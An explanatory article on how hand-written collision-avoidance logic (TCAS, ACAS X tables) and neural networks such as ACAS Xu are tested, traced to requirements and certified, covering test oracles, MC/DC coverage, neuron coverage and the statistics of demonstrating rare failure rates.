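# Testing, debugging and auditing hand-written algorithms and learned models in safety-critical decisions

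## Hand-written algorithms and learned models: one aircraft decision built both ways

Computers make or guide many decisions that lives can depend on, such as whether an aircraft should turn, when a car should brake, and how much of a drug a pump should deliver. Engineers build the logic for these decisions in two ways. For a hand-written algorithm, people write the rules themselves or write an explicit procedure that computes them. For a learned model, today usually a neural network, a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match example data, and those numbers then determine how the model responds to every later input. Both need testing before use and repair when they go wrong, but methods that suit one often fail on the other. The difference is clearest after a death, when an investigator has to establish what input the machine received, what output it produced,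 and why it did not produce a different one.

With written rules, such an inquiry can explain much of what happened. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342 collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The airliner carried TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. The system warned the crew about 20 seconds before the collision but never told them to climb or descend. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the system worked as designed. Its logic blocks all instructions to climb or descend below 900 feet above the ground during a descent, and the airliner was lower than that.

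The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, could also explain the threshold. When engineers set it, aircraft waiting on the ground to depart were triggering instructions in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce those false alarms, but nobody adjusted the threshold. The agency found that the probable cause of the accident was mainly a helicopter route too close to an approach path and overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It counted the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor. Its investigators could still trace the missing instruction to one written number and the reason for that number, which they could not have done if a neural network had withheld the instruction.

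### How written rules reach a decision

*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) sets out the steps of TCAS. The program divides the distance to the other aircraft, the intruder, by their closing speed. The result, called tau, is the time until the two aircraft would meet if nothing changed. For example, an intruder 18,000 feet away and closing at 600 feet per second has a tau of 30 seconds. If a slightly shortened tau falls below a threshold and the vertical gap passes a similar test, the program declares a threat.

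It then projects two flight paths, a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and that the aircraft accelerates at a quarter of gravity to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It uses hand-written comparisons to choose the direction and strength of its instruction. With some exceptions, it picks the direction that does not cross the intruder's altitude, if that gives a set minimum separation. Otherwise it picks the direction with more separation, and in a tie it picks down. It then looks for the mildest instruction in that direction that still keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

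The intended successor, a family of systems called ACAS X, works differently. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how engineers replaced the rules with a table of numbers. They first write down a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, with probabilities, and a price for each bad outcome: a large cost for a near collision, small ones for disturbing the pilots or reversing an instruction. The 2010 report gives the simplest version of such a price list as

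c = C + λA

where C is 1 if the encounter ends in a conflict and 0 if not, A is 1 if the system alerts, and λ is the price of an alert relative to a conflict. At λ = 0.01, the designers are willing to pay for a hundred alerts to prevent one conflict.

A method called dynamic programming then fills in the table. It divides the possible situations into discrete states and starts at the moment of potential collision, where the costs are known. It then steps back one unit of time and calculates the total cost of each action in each state by adding the action's own cost to the average cost of the states that might come next, weighted by their likelihood. The action with the lowest total cost is the best one for that state. The calculation repeats, column by column, until every state has its costs. In flight, the system only reads the table. In an example reported by the Flight Safety Foundation,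 levelling off had the lowest cost, 0.1, so ACAS X selected it.

People wrote the procedure and the models, set the costs, and retuned them over six rounds of simulation, but nobody chose the individual entries in the table. "Hand-written" therefore covers both rules that a person composed and tables that a person's procedure computed. The NTSB's comparison of the two generations lists "machine learning-based algorithms" under ACAS X, which is a looser use of the term. Radar data shaped the models of aircraft behaviour, but the step from models to table is an explicit computation that another team can repeat and check entry by entry.

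### ACAS Xu as a set of tables

According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the standards group RTCA SC-147 developed ACAS Xu, the family's version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn by 3. Seven variables describe the encounter. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) gives how many values the tables hold for each.

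| Variable | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 10 |
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 41 |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | 39 |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | 39 |
| v_own | own speed | 12 |
| v_int | intruder's speed | 12 |
| a_prev | previous advisory | 5, with one table for each |

Each table thus covers

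10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840

states, and the five together nearly 449 million. For every state a table stores five costs, one per advisory. To decide, the program takes the table that belongs to the previous advisory, rounds the measured values to the nearest grid point, reads the five costs there and issues the advisory with the lowest. Because sensors are imperfect, the full system does this for several plausible states at once and weights the results by how likely each state is.

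The problem with this design is its size. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a smaller version with 120 million points. Dynamic programming had produced hundreds of gigabytes of data, and the table still took up more than 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned the grid by a factor of 180. A modern phone can hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the team wanted something under about 120 megabytes that would run on the old certified computers.

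### The same function as 45 neural networks

A neural network can return five scores for an encounter without storing any encounter. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define the parts. A network consists of layers of nodes, and each node holds one number. The first layer holds the inputs. Each node in the next layer multiplies every number in the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative. That last operation has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. In symbols, with W for the weights and B for the biases, layer i computes

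V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i)

and passes the result on. The final layer leaves out the ReLU and gives the scores.

Their smallest example has one input, two hidden nodes and one output. Let the weights into the hidden nodes be 1 and −1, the weights out of them also be 1 and −1, and the biases be zero. An input of 3 gives hidden values of 3 and 0 and an output of 3. An input of −2 gives hidden values of 0 and 2 and an output of −2. The network returns its input unchanged, which is not obvious from the weights without working through the arithmetic.

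An ACAS Xu network is the same thing with more nodes. It has 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 nodes each and 5 outputs. None of its 13,305 weights and biases stands for a distance or threshold that an engineer could point to, the way the NTSB pointed to 900 feet.

A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, which make the network perform badly. It feeds in a batch of states from the table and uses a formula called the loss function to turn the differences between the network's scores and the table's into a single number. It then uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that number, makes all those small changes, and goes on to the next batch. Julian and colleagues trained their first, single large network on batches of 65,536 states and went through the whole table 1,200 times, which took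 four days.

People still make choices here, but indirectly. An ordinary loss function treats all errors of the same size alike. But in many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore imposed a larger penalty when the network scored the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. Their version selects the advisory with the highest score, whereas the prototypes that Katz and colleagues examined select the one with the lowest. An investigator who had a log of the five scores but did not know which convention applied could mistake the worst advisory for the best.

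The large network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long as the table lookup. That was too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders and has one second between advisories. So the team trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five possible previous advisories, and ran only one of them for each state. The array was 3 per cent faster than the table. At four bytes per number, 45 networks of the size that Katz and colleagues describe also take about 2.4 megabytes. However, the networks approximate the table, and at some states they give a different advisory.

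### The same function as exact diagrams

The 2026 work by Boniol and colleagues uses binary decision diagrams to reduce the tables to a similar size without approximating. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer, with every repeated part drawn only once. The order of the questions can affect its size. In the rule "(x and y) or (y and z)", if the first question is about y, a "no" makes the whole rule false and no further questions are needed. If the first question is about x, both branches need a question about y.

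The team wrote each grid position as 30 binary digits and built a diagram for each table. Neighbouring states mostly share an advisory, so large parts of each diagram are identical and can be merged. The order in which a diagram tests the digits again affects its size. For the table that follows a strong right turn, automatic reordering cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. Each table takes up 944 megabytes, while each diagram takes up between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. The team then generated about 1.5 million lines of C code from the diagrams and checked the code against every entry in the tables.

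The diagrams achieve part of the saving by keeping only the winning advisory and dropping the five costs. ACAS Xu has to combine the costs from each intruder when there are two or more, so the diagrams can handle only one intruder at a time. An investigator also cannot tell from them whether the winning advisory was only slightly better than the next best.

### Deterministic, robust, understandable, correct

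Disputes about the two kinds of system often run these four properties together, as if written programs had all of them and networks none.

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the complete input and state are the same. A trained network can be deterministic because its weights no longer change, and the same multiplications and additions, in the same order on the same hardware, give the same scores. Hand-written code can be nondeterministic if, for example, one task updates the intruder's altitude while another reads it, and the programmer forgot to make the second task wait. The advisory then depends on which task runs first, so two runs on identical sensor data can differ. ACAS Xu can give different advisories for the same geometry when the previous advisories differ. This is consistent with determinism because the previous advisory is part of the state.

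A system is robust if a slight change in the input doesn't alter a correct output. Boniol and colleagues write that neural networks "do not provide deterministic guarantees on their outputs" and warn that small input variations may produce wrong advisories. The warning is about robustness, and it can apply even to a network that always gives the same output for the same input. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network around five arbitrary input points. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the inputs altered the advisory; at the other two, a change of 0.05 was enough. The tables can also be sensitive to small changes. Because the lookup rounds to the nearest grid point, one more foot of distance can move a state into the next cell and change the advisory from "clear of conflict" to a turn. Any function with five possible outputs has boundaries between them, so the important question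 is whether those boundaries are in sensible places.

How well people can understand a system depends less on whether it was written by hand than one might expect. TCAS is entirely hand-written, but in 2010 Kochenderfer and colleagues found that it contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost", and reported that a recent correction to one part had caused unexpected problems in others. They acknowledged that engineers might not be able to understand optimised logic directly either. Two years later, they plotted a simplified version of the optimised logic, and TCAS veterans were surprised by a notch where the system delayed an alert about an intruder at nearly the same altitude. The delay turned out to be sound, because a short wait shows which aircraft will end up higher and avoids an instruction that would need reversing. People could work this out because the costs and probabilities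 behind the table were written down. Katz and colleagues say that manual reasoning about the networks is impossible.

An output is correct if it meets the specification, the statement of what the system must do. TCAS met its specification over the Potomac, but the specification was out of date. When the NTSB simulated the accident with the newer ACAS Xa and a limit of 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent. ACAS Xu also raises the question of whether the specification is right. Boniol and colleagues checked their exact diagrams against ten properties that Katz and colleagues had proposed for the networks, and four of the ten failed for at least one table. These failures may not all be faults, because two of the four properties originally concerned scores, which the diagrams do not hold, and Katz and colleagues had stated the other two for a single network each.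 But engineers trained and judged the networks against the tables, and Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the operational requirements above them should be the final authority.

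## How a tester knows that an output is wrong

To tell whether an output is wrong, a tester must compare it with the right answer, and the source of that answer is called the test oracle. For hand-written aviation software, the oracle is usually a written requirement. Developers spend much of their effort showing that every requirement traces to code and tests, and every line of code to a requirement.

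### From a requirement to its tests

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety) (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*). For levels A to C, developers first write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. Developers must then keep links in both directions between the requirements, the code and the tests.

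The 900-foot rule in TCAS can serve as an example. The wording below is an illustration, not a quotation from the TCAS documents.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| High-level requirement | During a descent below 900 feet above the ground, the system shall not issue instructions to climb or descend. |
| Low-level requirement | If the radio altimeter reads less than 900 feet and the vertical speed is less than zero, set "inhibit" to true. Otherwise set it to false. |
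| Code | `inhibit = (height < 900) && (vertical_speed < 0);` |
| Tests | Descending at 899 feet: true. Descending at 900 feet: false. Climbing at 899 feet: false. |

A companion requirement, with code and tests of its own, would make the program withhold instructions whenever "inhibit" is true.

The low-level requirement specifies details that the high-level one leaves open, such as which instrument supplies the height and whether level flight counts as a descent. It also gives the tester the expected outputs. Suppose the programmer typed `<=` instead of `<` before the 900. The faulty program gives the right output at 899 feet, but at exactly 900 feet it sets "inhibit" to true and the test fails. The tester can tell that this output is wrong without deciding whether pilots should get instructions at that height.

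Reviewers can also follow the links from code back to requirements. If a reviewer finds a line that blocks instructions above 40,000 feet, and no requirement mentions that height, then either someone forgot to write a requirement or the line should not be there. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) describe the point of tracing as letting developers justify each line of code by a requirement. But even a perfect chain only shows that the code meets its requirements, as TCAS did over the Potomac.

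### Where the chain breaks

Now suppose a neural network decides when to withhold an instruction. The high-level requirement can stay the same. The code only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, so a tester can check its arithmetic. But no weight in the network represents 900 feet or a descent, so a low-level requirement has nothing to link to. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to functions.

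A learned model's detailed behaviour comes from its training data. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) and concluded that the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, similarly write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training rather than from "shall" statements.

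The training data thus take the place of the low-level requirements, but they cover fewer cases. The low-level requirement in the table above covers every height and vertical speed, whereas a data set might contain one descent at 880 feet, marked "withhold", and one at 930 feet, marked "do not withhold". After training, the network's output will change somewhere between the two, at a height that nobody chose or approved.

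It is not obvious where trained models and their data sets fit in DO-178C. A 2022 proposal by Dmitriev and colleagues treats the trained model itself as the low-level requirements, since a programmer can write code directly from its arithmetic. *Runway Sign Classifier*, a later paper by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, treats the data sets as high-level requirements. The 2022 proposal works for level D software because the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements at that level. It therefore offers a way to certify minor functions, but doesn't show how to meet the objectives that apply to more critical software. The proposal also considers treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows for data that change a program's behaviour. Developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which the proposal considers impossible for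 a large model.

### Tasks that nobody can put into rules

A programmer can write a 900-foot threshold in one line, so a learned model would be a poor choice for that rule. But Vidot and colleagues write that classical programming "can hardly support" functions such as finding a runway in a camera image. They point out that weather, light and sensor flaws all change what a runway looks like, and that neither text nor a formal model can describe every case. Developers therefore collect images, possibly millions of them, and hope that the examples will complete the requirements.

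The main argument for using learned models is that they can handle tasks for which people cannot write an exact rule. Without such a rule, testers often have no written oracle for deciding which outputs are wrong, which makes the models hard to test. If people could state exactly which patterns of pixels show a runway, they could program that rule, and testers could check outputs against it.

The argument doesn't apply to every learned model. The ACAS Xu networks copy an existing table. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe another case, a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. In both cases, developers used a network to save memory or time, and a tester can still check its output against the table or the algorithm.

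For a perception task, developers can at least specify the conditions in which the system has to work, known as its operational design domain. The runway-sign project shows what this looks like in practice. Its system finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The requirements for the images name three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather (fair, rain, snow and fog) and four times of day (dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk). They also give three bands each for the distance to the sign, the height of the camera and its sideways offset. Together these make

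3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296

combinations of conditions. The team tagged its images with the requirements they meet, and a program turned the tags into a matrix of links and a chart of how well the images cover each requirement.

This restores some traceability, but the links now run from requirements to images instead of to code. A tag can show that the data include fog, but not that they include fog at dawn or that the network reads signs correctly in fog. The list also contains no night images and no signs more than 16 metres away, so good results don't show how the network performs in those conditions. Vidot and colleagues stress that developers have to describe the domain thoroughly and then show that the data represent it. Much of the second task remains undone here because the images came from flight simulators.

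### Substitutes for an oracle

A tester who has specified the conditions still doesn't have the right answer for each image. Testers face the oracle problem when they have no practical way to find the right output for an arbitrary input. Hand-written algorithms can have this problem too. Nobody can look at a random encounter between two aircraft and say with confidence which of five advisories is best. This is partly why engineers computed the ACAS Xu table instead of writing it by hand.

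For perception tasks, testers usually rely on human labels instead. A person can name the stop sign in a photograph without being able to write a rule for recognising one. But people mislabel images. Suppose that 20 images in a test set of 1,000 have wrong labels, and that the network classifies those 20 correctly but gets 10 others wrong. The test will report 30 errors, two-thirds of which are the labellers' mistakes. Checking these wastes time, but a mistake shared by the labellers and the network is more dangerous. If the same people labelled the training and test images, and regularly confused two similar signs, the network may have learned the same confusion, and the test will then count its wrong answers as right.

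Testers can also build the system twice and compare the outputs, which lets them check any input without asking a person. The runway-sign team built two networks with different designs. Different people wrote them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different simulators. In operation, a monitor passes on the first network's answer only if the second identifies the same sign and draws a similar box around it. The boxes count as similar if the area they share is at least 0.32 of the total area they cover, so two boxes of equal size can pass when each covers only about half of the other. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, so it doesn't show how accurate a box needs to be for safety.

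A more basic weakness is that a disagreement between the two networks shows that at least one is wrong but not which one, and the comparison misses errors that both make in the same way. The team used separate images and separate developers to make shared errors less likely, but both networks could still be wrong about an unusual sign missing from both data sets.

In a metamorphic test, the tester runs the system on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be, without needing to know the right output for either. Suppose the designers of a collision-avoidance system meant it to treat left and right alike. Mirroring an encounter, including the previous advisory, should then mirror the new advisory. If the system advises a strong right turn for an intruder on the left, it should advise a strong left turn in the mirrored encounter. A tester can run this check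 on millions of encounters.

A wrong system can satisfy the mirror relation, and a program that always answered "clear of conflict" would do so every time. A good system can also violate the relation in an exactly head-on encounter, which is its own mirror image. The aircraft has to turn one way or the other, and either turn breaks it. The tester must exempt such cases, and choosing them takes some of the knowledge that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

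Some metamorphic relations are safer to assume because both inputs describe the same situation. In ACAS Xu, the direction of an intruder directly behind the aircraft can be either 180 or −180 degrees, so the advisories for the two angles should match. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a simulated encounter in which the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder's direction wrapped from one angle to the other, a few seconds before a near collision. Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A metamorphic test comparing the advisories for the two angles might have exposed the inconsistency without showing which turn was correct.

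### The ACAS Xu table as an exact oracle

The ACAS Xu networks need none of these substitutes, because the table contains an answer for every state on its grid. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) require the output of two simplified, open-source relatives of the system to agree with the table at every grid point. The horizontal version uses 40 networks with 53,792 states each, so a computer can check them all. They train and test on the same data because they want each network to memorise the table. This would normally be a mistake, because a network can memorise its examples and then fail on new ones.

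Boniol and colleagues used the full ACAS Xu tables in this way to test five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory. They grouped the states by the advisory in the tables and counted how often each network gave the same one.

| Network | Agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table gives a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
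| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

The networks agreed with the table far less often where the aircraft had to manoeuvre. Boniol and colleagues explain that the "clear of conflict" regions are large and uniform, whereas the regions that require turns are narrow and have complicated boundaries. An overall average would hide this difference in agreement. If nine states in ten were clear of conflict, for example, network 1 would match the table about 94 per cent of the time even though it got more than four in ten of the turns wrong.

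However, the test may not have been fair. Each network has to copy the table for only one value of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Boniol and colleagues picked the first network for each previous advisory, which is the one for τ = 0 in Bak and Tran's numbering. But each table covers ten values of τ, and the 2026 paper describes comparing all the states in each test set, without mentioning any restriction to one value. If there was no such restriction, the real system would have used a different network for nine in ten of the table's states.

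Testing across all values of τ would probably lower the scores, because τ is not among a network's inputs. The network for τ = 0 has to give the same advisory whether the aircraft are already at the same altitude or far from it, yet Julian and colleagues found that the region of strong turns shrinks as τ grows. The size of the drop is hard to estimate, since the structure of the 2026 diagrams suggests that τ has only a limited influence on the advisory.

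The table may also have been the wrong version. Julian and colleagues trained their networks on a table with little more than a quarter as many states as the five tables of 2026. The networks distinguish nine values of τ instead of ten, and Bak and Tran describe them as a compression of an early prototype. The networks are also hard to match up, because the small ones that Julian and colleagues describe have 45 nodes in each layer and the ones in the 2026 test have 50. If the designers changed an advisory between versions, the test would count an error against a network that had copied the old table perfectly.

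Tests on the matching table give much higher figures. Julian and colleagues' first, large network reproduced 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turns. Its overall error rate was about 2 per cent, so it must have made fewer mistakes on "clear of conflict" states than on turns. The weakness on turns therefore appears in a fair comparison too, although it is much smaller. That network had around 600,000 weights and biases, about 45 times as many as each of the small ones, so its results can't show how well a small network would do. Christensen and colleagues report at least 97 per cent agreement for the best networks on their simplified tables, and cite 95.4 and 95.8 per cent from an earlier study of ACAS Xu itself. These are overall averages, which could hide the same weakness on turns.

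The 57 to 70 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well a small network can copy its own table. To measure that, a tester would have to run each of the 45 networks at its own value of τ, compare its outputs with the table it was trained on, and report turns separately.

Even then, a mismatch would only show that the network had failed to copy the table, not that its advisory was more dangerous. Julian and colleagues ran the large network and its table through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and near collisions occurred in about 1.5 of every 10,000 with the table and 1.3 with the network. With the final set of small networks and an updated table, the rates were almost equal. They attribute the network's better results in some encounters to its output, which changes gradually between grid points where the table has to round. In one encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than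 the table and avoided a near collision. A tester using the table as the oracle would have marked those early alerts as errors.

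## How much testing is enough

Even a tester who knows the right output for every input has to decide when to stop testing. The ACAS Xu tables cover hundreds of millions of states, and a camera can produce more images than anyone could check. Aviation developers mostly decide by measuring how much of the program's code their tests have run, but that measure is almost useless for a neural network. Testers can count trials without a failure for any kind of system, but nobody can run enough trials to establish the very low failure rates that aviation demands.

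### Covering the code

Testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program those tests exercised. If no test runs a line of code, they have to find out why. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) warns against writing the missing test from the code itself, because testers then tend to accept whatever the code outputs as the expected answer.

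The weakest measure is statement coverage, which requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Suppose a program should divide z by x if "x > 1 and y = 0". A test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the division, but it would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. A tester can meet this requirement for "A or B" by keeping B false and switching A, but would then miss a program that ignored B.

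Trying every combination of conditions would expose both mistakes, but a decision with n conditions can have 2ⁿ combinations. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of the most critical software in five aircraft units, which found two decisions with 36 or more conditions. Thirty-six independent conditions have about 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to test at 100 tests per second.

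Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a compromise that requires tests to show, for each condition, that changing it alone changes the decision's outcome. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, so 37 could be enough for the one with 36 conditions. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, required statement coverage for software levels A to C, decision coverage for A and B, and MC/DC for A only. DO-178C still uses all three measures.

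In an invented example, a program must withhold instructions to climb or descend if the aircraft is descending (A) and either it is below 900 feet (B) or its height reading is invalid (C). Four tests are enough to achieve MC/DC for this decision, "A and (B or C)".

| Test | A: descending | B: below 900 feet | C: reading invalid | Expected: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
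| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. If the programmer had typed "A and B and C", test 1 would fail.

But suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and typed "(A and B) or C". This faulty program passes all four tests, which also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The fault appears only when the aircraft is not descending and its height reading is invalid. The program then withholds instructions that it should give. Changing test 2 to "false, false, true" would expose the fault. The new set also achieves full MC/DC on the correct code, since tests 2 and 4 now differ only in A. A test set can therefore achieve full MC/DC and still miss a fault that another set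 with full MC/DC would find.

MC/DC also treats "below 900 feet" as either true or false. Tests at 500 and 2,000 feet cover both outcomes, but a program that mistakenly used 800 would pass them. Coverage also can't reveal a missing requirement, because there is no code to measure. Code that implements an outdated requirement, such as the 900-foot limit in TCAS, can pass too. Full MC/DC does show that the tests reached every decision and that each condition affected the outcome of its decision. This makes it less likely that the program contains behaviour that no requirement explains.

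### Why code coverage fails for a network

The only real decision in the code that runs an ACAS Xu network, apart from picking the best score at the end, is whether a number is negative. The code checks this at all 300 hidden nodes for every input, and a typical input makes some of the numbers negative and others positive, so a single test can cover both outcomes. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100 per cent code coverage. They conclude that developers can meet the standard's coverage objectives for a network, but that meeting them shows little about its behaviour, which depends on the weights.

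Hand-written algorithms can have the same problem. A few tests can cover the short program that reads the ACAS Xu table while leaving almost every entry unread. But testers can check the table entry by entry, which they can't do with a network because it has no entries.

Researchers have tried to invent an equivalent measure for networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, which counts nodes instead of lines of code. It is the share of nodes whose value rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. The paper's tool searched for inputs that activated new nodes and also made several networks trained for the same task give different outputs.

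The two-node network described earlier, which returns its input unchanged, shows that tests can achieve full neuron coverage and still miss a fault. An input of 3 activates the first hidden node and an input of −2 activates the second, so these two tests give full coverage at a threshold of zero. Suppose training had given the first hidden node a weight of 1.5 and a bias of −1.5. The network would still pass both tests, returning 3 for 3, because 1.5 × 3 − 1.5 = 3, and −2 for −2. But it would return 6 for 5, and 3 would be the only positive input it got right.

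Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on larger networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They generated test sets designed to raise neuron coverage and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs, and outputs more skewed towards particular answers.

Aviation doesn't appear to have settled on a replacement. The runway-sign team's chart shows how well the images cover operating conditions rather than the network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on work done between 2021 and 2024, still recommends developing new standards and certification processes for AI. It also considers run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor watches the system in operation and a backup can take over.

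### What a run without failures shows

Testers can also ignore the inside of the system and count failures. Software doesn't wear out, and it either contains a fault or does not, but its failures can be treated as random because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will arrive. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, a random input has a probability of 0.001 of causing a failure.

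Let p be the probability of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the system passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) uses this formula to work out how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester sets the probability of a clean record at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

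Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial, not that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true.

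The test has to be long enough that a system with a failure rate right at the limit would fail three times on average. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the tester needs over 50% more trials to make the same claim.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the formula requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Running day and night, one unit would take about 340,000 years to complete those hours, and 10,000 units would take about 34 years.

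Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish such rates for any software of this kind. They first considered only a program's inputs and outputs, not how it works inside, so this part of their argument applies to neural networks as much as to written rules. They then examined two ways developers might hope to avoid the long wait.

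One approach is to find and fix faults one at a time, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the data for each of six programs from that experiment and assumed the trend would continue down to the target failure rate. They calculated how long testers would need to find the last fault alone that they had to fix to reach it. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. They are so long because testers find the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones show up ever more rarely.

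The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli also imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and share a failure once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no shared failure, so the developers might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 in 10 billion hours. The true rate would be over 300 times higher. The runway-sign monitor, which compares two networks, has the same weakness, because a long period without a shared error doesn't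 show that the networks fail independently.

For less extreme failure rates, testing can be enough. Testing for a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours without a failure, which ten units can complete in about four months. The time needed also depends on how many decisions the system makes. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling ten inputs per second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, whereas one handling a single input per day would need 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that testers need time to check whether each answer is right.

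Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this, and Ashmore warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For the most critical functions, however, Butler and Finelli's calculation implies that developers must rely on other evidence, such as a mathematical proof.

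### Driverless miles

Road deaths are common enough to make the calculation less hopeless. Kalra and Paddock put the US rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

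Estimating the actual death rate takes much longer. When deaths are rare and independent, the uncertainty in their number grows with its square root, so a count of x deaths gives a rate that is accurate to within about 1.96/√x at 95 per cent confidence. To get within 20 per cent, a fleet would have to record

(1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same 100 cars would need 400 years. A safer car would need even more miles, because the deaths would take longer to accumulate.

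When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total had been just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding around 50 million miles a quarter.

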